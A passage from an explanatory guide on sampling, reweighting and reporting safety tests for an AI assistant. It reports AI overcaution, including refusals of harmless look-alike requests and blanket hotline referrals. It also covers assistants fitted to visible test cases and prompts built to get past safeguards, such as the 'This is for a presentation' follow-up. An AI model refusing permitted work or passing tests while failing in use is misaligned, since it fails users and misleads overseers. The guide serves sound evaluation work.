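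With only 50 runs, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester who knew every outcome in advance could have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. A much simpler rule, which multiplies impact by the failure rate observed so far and occasionally picks a scenario at random, found 82%. A rule that used failure rates alone found 66%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning where the agent fails, and a smaller part came from knowing the impact. The advantage shrank as the budget approached the total number of recorded runs.

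However, the measure makes this kind of search look better than it is, because it counts every failed run, including repeated failures of the same scenario that may all come from a single fault. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. They also warn against treating a scenario as safe because the method rarely ran it. If the invented company uses such a search, it should let the search allocate only the cases above the floors, so that a few early passes can't stop the testing of crisis messages.

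## Reporting results from an over-sampled test

After over-sampling, the pooled failure rate (the share of all test cases that failed) no longer estimates how often the assistant fails in use. With the severity-weighted split and the same failure rates as before, the invented company should expect about 187 failures in its 10,000 cases, or 1.87%. In use, the assistant fails on 1.04% of requests. The pooled rate is higher because the three dangerous slices make up 69% of the cases but only 1% of traffic.

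The pooled rate also changes with the split. An equal split would give 2.0% for the same assistant. Suppose last year's test was proportional and gave 1.04%. This year's version fails a fifth less often in every slice, but the company has switched to the severity-weighted split, so the pooled rate is 1.50%. Anyone who compares the two figures will conclude that the assistant now fails 44% more often.

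### Reweighting by traffic share

*Reweighting* corrects this by multiplying each slice's failure rate by its traffic share and adding up the results. If testers see x failures in a slice's m cases, and s is its traffic share, the estimated overall rate is

Σ s × x / m.

We can also get the same answer by counting how many real requests each test case stands for. Suppose the company draws its cases from 100 million logged requests, which include 50,000 crisis messages. If it tests 2,010 of the crisis messages, each tested message stands for about 25 logged ones.

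| Slice | Cases | Expected failures | Requests each case stands for | Failures in 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 2,742 | 27.4 | 35,011 | 960,000 |
| Billing | 362 | 7.2 | 8,287 | 60,000 |
| Medication questions | 3,417 | 68.3 | 249 | 17,000 |
| Account recovery | 1,469 | 44.1 | 68 | 3,000 |
| Crisis language | 2,010 | 40.2 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 187 | | 1,041,000 |

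The last column adds up to 1.04% of 100 million. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general rule in 1952, which is to weight each sampled item by one divided by its probability of selection. The rule also works when items within a slice have different probabilities. According to the manual for SAS, a statistics package, users should supply these weights whenever they sample some strata more heavily than others.

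The standard error of the reweighted rate is the square root of the variance that Neyman allocation minimises, Σ s² × p(1 − p) / m, where p is each slice's measured failure rate. Here it is 0.18 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The traffic shares, s, must be squared. *Stratified Sampling*, a chapter of online course notes, omits the squares from its general formula for a mean, although its worked example includes them. Without them, the company would calculate a standard error of 0.96 points, about five times too large.

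### The precision lost

Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is less precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size. The *design effect* is the variance of the reweighted estimate divided by the variance that the random sample would give. It is about 3.3 for the severity-weighted split, so the company's 10,000 cases measure the overall failure rate about as precisely as 3,050 random cases would.

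Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, gave a shortcut that needs only the weights:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each case and the sums run over all the cases. It gives about 2,950 here. The shortcut assumes that weights and failures are unrelated, which is close enough to true in this example because the everyday cases dominate both calculations.

Each estimate from a test has its own design effect. For expected loss, the design effect is about 0.008, so the same 10,000 cases give as precise an estimate as more than a million random ones.

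### Over-sampling and correcting at Pinterest

Pinterest has used this kind of correction every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates what share of all views go to posts that break a given policy. Violations are rare, so the system favours posts that a safety model considers risky. The chance p that a given draw picks a post is proportional to

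views × (risk score + ε),

where ε is a small constant that gives every post some chance. A language model that can read images then labels each chosen post as violating (1) or not (0), and the estimate is

Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p).

Because p already includes the number of views, the views cancel, and each post in the sample has a weight of 1/(risk score + ε). A post with a score of 0.9 is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as a post with the same number of views and a score of 0.1, and counts about a ninth as much.

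In three policy areas, drawing posts by risk score as well as views yielded 6 to 11 times as many violations as drawing by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation with 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% were violations. With 10,000 draws, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%.

Favouring risky posts too strongly widened the interval. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This happens because the safety model rates some violations as harmless. When the fourth power is used, those violations almost never enter the sample, but each one that does has a very large weight.

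When the simulated risk scores became less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the intervals widened by 27% to 63%. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, as long as every post has some chance of being sampled.

Pinterest keeps its real estimates confidential, so outsiders can't check them. The system counts every violation equally, so it is evidence that over-sampling and reweighting work in practice, but not that severity weights do. False alarms can inflate the measured rate too, so when the rate jumps, Pinterest relabels the same posts and has experts check the ones that influence the estimate most.

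The method would be harder to apply to the invented company's crisis messages, which are ten times rarer than the simulated violations. In the earlier classifier example, a reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged messages will usually find no crisis messages. If one turns up, it represents about 990 crisis messages, nearly twice the number in the whole slice.

### Known chances of selection

Reweighting works only if testers know each case's chance of selection, at least relative to the others, and every request in the slice had some chance of being selected. If the company draws crisis cases only from flagged messages, reweighting can't account for the hints and private codes that the classifier missed. The company should then label its results as describing only flagged crisis messages.

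Pinterest's simulation shows that giving a case a very small chance of selection is nearly as bad as giving it none. Kim and colleagues, who searched for maths problems that models get wrong, guard against this with *defensive sampling*, which mixes ordinary draws with those aimed at finding failures. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, no case can have a weight above ten.

A challenge set fails the first condition because nobody knows how likely its authors were to include a given message. The earlier result of 60 failures in 300 hard crisis cases, a rate of 20%, is therefore consistent with very different failure rates in use. If 1% of real crisis messages resemble these cases and the assistant handles all the others well, it fails on 0.2% of real crisis messages. If half of them do, it fails on at least 10%.

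In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says it built its challenging prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. It repeats the warning for its tests of how the model treats users under 18.

Choosing cases that an earlier model failed also distorts comparisons between models. In one of the Astra tests, other models wrote prompts designed to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's earlier models. Those earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how the prompts were made. Chance can also make a later result look better. If a company collects 300 cases that its assistant failed once, and the assistant fails each of them half the time, a second run of the unchanged assistant will produce only about 150 failures.

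### A random part and a hard part

The company still needs hard cases to find faults, so the best solution is to split each dangerous slice's test cases into two labelled parts. The random part contains only cases drawn at random from the slice's traffic, and the company uses it to estimate the failure rate, calculate the interval and compare the rate with the ceiling. The hard part contains all other cases, including past incidents, experts' scenarios and synthetic messages, even if some turn out to be easy.

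Suppose the company moves 300 cases from the random part to a hard part in each of the three dangerous slices. This leaves 3,117 random cases for medication, 1,169 for account recovery and 1,710 for crisis language. The standard error of expected loss rises only from 3,480 to about 3,660.

OpenAI already reports results for challenging prompts separately from results for representative ones. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section for each. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents the results for representative prompts as rates in use, such as an estimated 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns.

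The two tests of GPT-5.6 showed different problems. On the challenging prompts, the new models did about as well as earlier ones except on gore. In replayed traffic, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns with the flagship model, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only changes OpenAI found statistically significant. It used a lenient 10% threshold and did not correct for testing several categories, so one of these two changes could easily be due to chance.

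For the hard part of the test, the company should report counts and describe the failures, for example "52 of 300 hard crisis cases failed, compared with 60 for the previous version on the same cases". It can also name cases that every version has to pass. If the assistant sends a reset link to an address the account has never used, that single failure is enough to stop the release, whatever the failure rate in the random part.

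### Three test sets that can't be compared

Mixing up test sets with different compositions can mislead even careful readers. Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to classify road crashes by how badly people were hurt. Only 0.53% of Tennessee's 624,392 recorded crashes were fatal. They sampled the records in three ways: at random, with a similar number from every county, and with equal numbers at each of five severity levels. They trained a separate model on each sample and tested it on held-out crashes from the same sample.

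The F1 score in the table combines the share of fatal crashes that the model finds with the share of its "fatal" labels that are correct.

| Sample | Crashes in test set | Fatal crashes in test set | Overall accuracy | F1 score for fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | 10 | 81.4% | 17.4% |
| By county | 2,940 | 22 | 79.1% | 26.7% |
| Balanced by severity | 2,465 | 493 | 58.0% | 65.9% |

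The models can't be soundly compared by accuracy, where the balanced model looks worst, or by results on fatal crashes, where it looks best. A model that always answered "no apparent injury" would be right 79% of the time on the random test set and 20% of the time on the balanced one, because those are the shares of such crashes in each set.

The F1 scores also depend on the mix. Suppose a model finds 70% of fatal crashes and wrongly labels 5% of the others as fatal. Its F1 score would be about 74% on the balanced test set but about 8% on the random one, where it would correctly identify seven fatal crashes and wrongly label about 150 of the 2,990 others as fatal. The scores of 17.4% and 26.7% are also based on so few fatal crashes that a few different answers would change them a lot.

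Saroj and colleagues warn against ranking the three models on these figures. They recommend testing every model on the same untouched set with the natural mix of crashes and, if useful, on a second, shared set that is balanced. The equivalent for an AI assistant is to keep the same slices and the same two parts from one version to the next, and to compare results only within the same slice and part.

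### Why the reweighted total can't decide the release

Reweighting gives an accurate overall failure rate, but it reduces the weight of the rare slices to their share of traffic. One extra everyday failure raises the reweighted rate as much as 1,407 extra crisis failures. The earlier rise in the crisis failure rate from 2% to 40% would again move the overall rate by only 0.019 percentage points, about a tenth of its standard error. If the company reported only the overall rate, readers would not see what the 2,010 crisis cases showed.

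The pooled rate would rise sharply, from 1.87% to about 9.5%, because pooling in effect gives a crisis failure 1,407 times the weight of an everyday one. Nobody chose that ratio, and it changes with the split. Someone who wants a measure that is sensitive to crisis failures can use expected loss, which also gives them more weight but uses weights that people have discussed.

The release decision should therefore depend on the separate slices. Suppose the company has fixed many of the faults in medication and crisis responses and is testing a new version. Before the test, it set a 1% ceiling and a minimum of 300 random cases for each dangerous slice. It also decided to judge English crisis messages separately from those in other languages. The table uses 90% intervals, which leave 5% on each side, so the upper end of each interval is the 95% bound the company uses for its ceilings.

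| Slice | Traffic share | Random cases | Failures | Failure rate (90% interval) | Ceiling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 96% | 2,742 | 27 | 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | None | Reported only |
| Billing | 3% | 362 | 7 | 1.9% (0.9–3.6%) | None | Reported only |
| Medication questions | 0.85% | 3,117 | 19 | 0.6% (0.4–0.9%) | 1% | Pass |
| Account recovery | 0.10% | 1,169 | 33 | 2.8% (2.1–3.8%) | 1% | Fail |
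| Crisis language, English | 0.047% | 1,610 | 8 | 0.5% (0.2–0.9%) | 1% | Pass |
| Crisis language, other | 0.003% | 100 | 0 | 0% (0–3.0%) | 1% | Insufficient evidence |

A slice with enough cases passes if the upper end of its interval is below the ceiling and fails otherwise. A slice with fewer cases than its floor is marked "insufficient evidence", unless the failures already seen show that the rate is above the ceiling. The company should count different situations towards the floor, not rewordings of the same one.

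This version can't be released yet, because account recovery fails outright. The reweighted overall failure rate is 1.01%, almost the same as the old version's 1.04%, so it shows neither this problem nor the drop of about 70% in failures on medication questions. Expected loss does show the improvement, falling from 47,400 to about 27,000 per million requests. The company can publish the reweighted rate and expected loss below the table, and use the rate to check whether the assistant fails about as often after release as the test predicted.

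The last row, with no failures in 100 cases, has the best result in the table but the weakest evidence. Most readers would take it for a pass if the table had no separate verdict for missing evidence. The company can collect at least 200 more cases, or send these conversations to trained staff until it has them. It should also list any kinds of request it didn't test at all, as Hüger did when his selection left out glare.

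Merging the two crisis rows would hide the problem. Together they have 8 failures in 1,710 cases and an upper bound of about 0.8%, which is a pass. The company therefore has to define the rows before it sees the results. If staff can merge and split slices afterwards, they can nearly always find an arrangement in which a weak slice passes.

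## Side effects, upkeep and how to review an allocation

An assistant can pass every slice in the release table and still treat many people badly by being too careful. If developers adjust it until it passes hundreds of crisis cases, it may start referring anyone who mentions death to a hotline. If they do the same with cases about stolen accounts, it may start refusing to help the accounts' owners.

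### Hotlines for people who don't need them

Language models often refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of the programming question "How to kill a python process". It explains that training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often can also make it refuse these harmless ones more often.

Testers can't detect overcaution if all their cases are dangerous. In one study covered by the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, however low the risk. If the test had included only urgent cases, every recommendation would have looked correct.

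*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two safety-training methods that did about equally well on harmful requests. Of 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, the model refused 53% before this training, 66% after training with the first method, and almost all after training with the second. The prompts were chosen because widely used models tend to refuse them, so ordinary users would see much lower refusal rates.

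Users notice over-caution. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems, according to the news report *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

A system can also be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's health assistant underrated 52% of serious emergencies but told 64.8% of people who were not in danger to seek immediate care. Its suicide alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from Mount Sinai, which ran the study, reports that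 the worst problems were at the two clinical extremes. Making such a system more cautious in every case would reduce the number of emergencies it underrates but increase the number of people it sends to immediate care unnecessarily.

Testers can measure both errors by adding *matched harmless cases*, which share a topic or wording with a dangerous case but call for ordinary help.

| Dangerous case | Matched harmless case | Over-cautious response |
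|---|---|---|
| A user in despair asks how many tablets would be fatal | A parent asks which tablets to lock away from a toddler | Withholds the answer and gives a hotline |
| A user writes a goodbye letter to their children | A user writes a goodbye letter to colleagues before changing jobs | Asks whether the user is safe |
| Someone wants a reset link sent to an address the account has never used | The owner, on a new phone, wants a link sent to the registered address | Refuses, or locks the account |

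Some published evaluations include both safe and unsafe cases. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides 580 prompts in 12 types, with safe and unsafe examples of each. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both wrongful refusal and wrongful compliance in a large audit of language models. Anthropic divides its single-message self-harm cases into concerning, benign and ambiguous ones.

For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested benign requests in the same 16 policy areas and the same languages as harmful ones. Adding the consumer app's standing instructions cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply from 5.3% to 0.5%, but raised the share of benign requests refused from 0% to 0.34%. If those rates held in use and benign requests on these topics outnumbered harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, the wrong refusals the instructions caused would outnumber the harmful replies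 they prevented. The instructions could still be worth having, since a harmful reply is usually much worse than a refusal, but judging that requires measuring both rates.

Matched harmless cases need their own slice and floor, because a random everyday sample contains too few of them. Suppose 5,000 of the invented assistant's million daily requests are harmless look-alikes, ten times the number of real crisis messages. Only about 14 of its 2,742 everyday test cases will be look-alikes. If a new version wrongly sends a fifth of look-alikes to a hotline, it will fail about 1,000 users a day. The everyday sample will contain only about three extra failures on top of the usual 27, which is easy to mistake for chance, while a separate slice of 300 look-alikes would contain about 60.

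The ceiling can be looser than for crisis messages. If the company draws 300 look-alikes at random from its logs and sets a ceiling of 5%, it can allow up to eight failures.

Checking ordinary conversations is useful, but it doesn't replace testing look-alikes, which are harmless conversations that resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the new safety notes. But everyday chats contain few look-alikes, so the model could be too cautious in many look-alikes without this comparison showing it.

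The company should record unneeded referrals separately from dangerous replies. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for emotional support, also codes formulaic redirections separately from unsafe replies, even when users dislike the redirections.

Wrongful lockouts also need a severity weight. Suppose the old version hands ten accounts a day to strangers. The new one hands over one but refuses 95 of the 950 owners who ask for help each day. With weights of 300 for a stolen account and 10 for a lockout, the daily loss falls from 3,000 to 1,250. The new version is worse if a lockout's weight is above about 28, which it could be when people need the account to get at their money or medical records.

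### How a test set wears out

Developers read the failed cases, change the assistant and run the test again. After several rounds, the assistant may handle those cases well without handling other crisis messages any better. The sign of this is better performance on familiar cases than on new ones.

To check whether developers have fitted an assistant to its test cases, a company can divide its hard crisis cases at random into a visible set and a held-back set that the developers can't read. If the assistant fails 3 of 300 visible cases but 18 of 300 held-back ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the visible set. Once they read a held-back case to fix a fault, that case becomes visible and the company needs a replacement. The company also has to keep held-back conversations out of the training data.

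Developers can pass even a hidden test by chance if they try often enough. A version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 cases with no failures. If developers submit 20 such versions, each tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company should count the attempts and run a second fresh sample when a pass comes after many failures.

A test set can also become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the top five models' scores were too close to distinguish the models reliably. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) used a simpler standard, a score of 80%, and found that at least one family of models had already reached it on nearly every reasoning benchmark released before 2025. That score would be far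 too low for crisis messages, but safety test sets saturate too. On two of the four published sets that Stamatis and colleagues ran, all the models they tried responded safely nearly every time.

A test set's age is a poor guide to when it needs replacing. In the benchmark study, 43% of the sets released in the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger sets were less saturated, partly because small differences count as real under the study's measure when a set is large. Sets written by experts also seemed to last longer.

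Akhtar and colleagues found no advantage for private test sets and advise against relying on secrecy alone. Their sample had only four private sets, so this is weak evidence. Hiding cases stops developers from fitting the assistant to particular messages, but it can't stop a set from becoming easy as models improve.

Saturation is a problem mainly for the hard cases. If the assistant passes 300 new crisis cases drawn at random from traffic, the company has the evidence it wants for its ceiling. Before treating a hard set as solved, testers can alter it slightly. The mental-health chatbot Ash gave harmful responses in 0.4% of runs on one set of self-harm prompts, but in 10% when testers followed up with "This is for a presentation."

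The random part of each slice stays useful longer if the company redraws it from recent traffic for every version. For the hard part, a reasonable starting rule is to replace a quarter of the cases at each release, and more if the assistant passes nearly all of them. The company then has to run the old version on the new cases too, or it can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better assistant or an easier test. Anthropic notes that, because of routine updates to the tests, its earlier models' scores differ from those in its earlier reports.

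The company can retire a hard set when several versions in a row have passed both the original cases and altered ones, but it should keep the cases based on real incidents. When Anthropic retired its test on influence operations, it made sure the replacement covered the same threats. It also judged another test's result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated.

### Changes that should reopen the allocation

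A sensible allocation can become wrong when the assistant changes, even if the test stays the same. Suppose the invented assistant could at first only explain how to recover an account, so a failure meant confusing instructions and had a weight of 5. The company then gives it a tool that sends reset links. A failure can now let a thief into the account, so the weight rises to 300. Account recovery still makes up 0.10% of traffic, but under the severity-weighted rule it now gets 1,469 of the 10,000 cases instead of 29. The company has to update the allocation before it switches the tool on.

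Traffic shares can also change quickly when a product reaches different people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental-health chatbot, 13% of users in a general group screened positive for suicide risk, compared with 20.5% in a group with clinical symptoms. If crisis language rose from 0.05% to 0.10% of the invented assistant's traffic, its allocation under the same rule would rise from 2,010 cases to about 3,350, but the floor would stay the same.

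| Event | What may have changed | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or permission | Severity | Rate the slice again and test with the tool before release |
| A new model, new instructions or new routing | Failure rates | Run every dangerous slice again, up to its floor |
| A new country, language or customer group | Traffic shares and wording | Estimate the shares again and collect local cases |
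| A serious incident or near miss | The list of known dangers | Write new cases and search the logs for similar requests |
| A new law or policy | The right response | Change the standard and grade old cases again |

Routing between models is easy to overlook. In 2025 OpenAI started switching sensitive conversations to safer models partway through, so testing only the original model wouldn't show what those users receive.

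After an incident, the company should add the original request to the cases that every version must pass. It can then write several situations with the same underlying fault, add matched harmless cases, and hold some of them back. These all belong in the hard part of the test. A single dramatic incident usually doesn't justify raising a severity weight, unless it shows the harm is worse than staff had assumed.

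Incidents can also show that a measured failure rate is wrong. At a rate of 0.5%, the assistant should mishandle about 17 or 18 of its 3,500 crisis messages a week. At that rate, the chance of 30 or more failures in a week is below 1%. If staff confirm 30, the true number is probably higher, since they won't find every failure.

### Choosing what to retest first

Between releases, developers may change the prompt several times a week, and a full test after every edit would be expensive. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tested a method for deciding which slices to retest first, using a coding agent and 500 tasks that involve fixing real software issues. Their software grouped these into slices of 5 to 19 tasks by how the agent had worked on them and whether it had succeeded.

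After each change, the method runs one to four tasks from every slice. It compares the results and the agent's logs with those of the old version, then ranks the slices by how likely each is to have got worse. The study covered four changes.

| Change | Issues fixed before | Issues fixed after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
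| Model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt revision | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt revision | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The overall score rose in three of the four cases, but 7 to 13 slices got worse each time. Some of those declines are probably noise, because a slice counted as worse if even one more task failed. The software also deliberately grouped tasks that the old version had solved, and a slice in which the old version solved everything can only stay the same or get worse.

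The method beat random order by 8% to 34% with one task per slice, and by 37% to 46% with four, on a measure of how early the worse slices appear in the list. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage because Muse and colleagues report the best of 12 variants for each change. They also evaluated the rankings on samples in which half the slices had got worse. Running four tasks in each of 52 slices already uses 208 of the 500 tasks.

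The method doesn't account for severity, so it would rank a likely decline in summary quality above a slightly less likely decline in the handling of crisis messages. The invented company could multiply each slice's estimated decline by its traffic share and severity weight. It should use the resulting ranking only to decide what to check first after small edits, and still run the minimum number of tests on every dangerous slice before a release. The study didn't cover the addition of new tools, which is the change most likely to make account recovery failures more severe.

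### Common failures and harms nobody listed

A team that spends months on crisis messages can miss a mild fault that annoys thousands of people a day. The usual sign is a rise in complaints or corrections from ordinary users while results for dangerous slices improve. The everyday floor protects against this, as long as the company draws its cases at random and lets nobody replace them with more interesting ones.

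A random sample also includes requests that nobody thought to put in a slice. OpenAI's replayed traffic would have revealed calculator hacking this way. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* describes a more serious example, from a chatbot that gives information about Parkinson's disease. The researchers used an AI system to screen 2,035 real conversations and reviewed 224 that the system had flagged or users had criticised. They confirmed five critical failures, three of which involved explicit suicidality. Someone who planned the chatbot's tests around its purpose could easily have left out suicide.

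The company's sample of 2,742 everyday cases has a 95% chance of including a new kind of failure only if that failure affects at least 0.11% of everyday requests. An automated grader may also miss failures that aren't in its instructions, so people should read a few hundred of the responses without a checklist and note anything that worries them.

Some harms don't appear in any single response. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can develop even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. To find these harms, the company would have to sample users instead of messages and, with their consent, follow their conversations over several weeks.

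### What official rules require

Official rules leave most of these decisions to the company. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but lets the providers choose the thresholds. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations document how likely and how large each impact is, but doesn't prescribe how much risk they may accept. Neither document sets a minimum number of tests for rare, severe cases.

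Since January 2026, a more specific rule in California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). The study notes that current laws and frameworks don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user refuses. It considers an initial refusal normal, since only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call. A company that tests only whether its assistant makes the referral will therefore miss what happens after a refusal in many real conversations. It will also miss unnecessary referrals.

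### A checklist for reviewers

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Did the company fix its slices, ceilings and floors before testing? | A dated copy of the rules, and how often two people agreed when applying them |
| Do the severity weights mean what they seem to? | The trade-offs staff accepted, and the allocation recalculated with weights ten times higher and lower |
| Does each dangerous slice have enough cases? | The number of different situations, and the claim that number supports |
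| Do the cases resemble real requests? | The source and language of each case, and examples the search missed |
| Can the grader be trusted on this version? | Its error rates on known good and bad responses, and human checks of every failure it reported |
| Is the assistant too cautious? | Results for matched harmless cases, and the weight given to a wrongful lockout |
| Has the test worn out? | Failure rates on visible, held-back and new cases, and the number of versions submitted |
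| Is the allocation up to date? | A list of new tools, models and user groups, with the date of the last severity rating |
| Do incidents lead to new cases? | Three recent incidents, with the cases each one produced |
| Would the company notice a common or unexpected failure? | The size and date of the random sample, and notes from people who read it without a checklist |
| What did the company leave untested? | A list of the gaps, and the name of the person who accepted each one |
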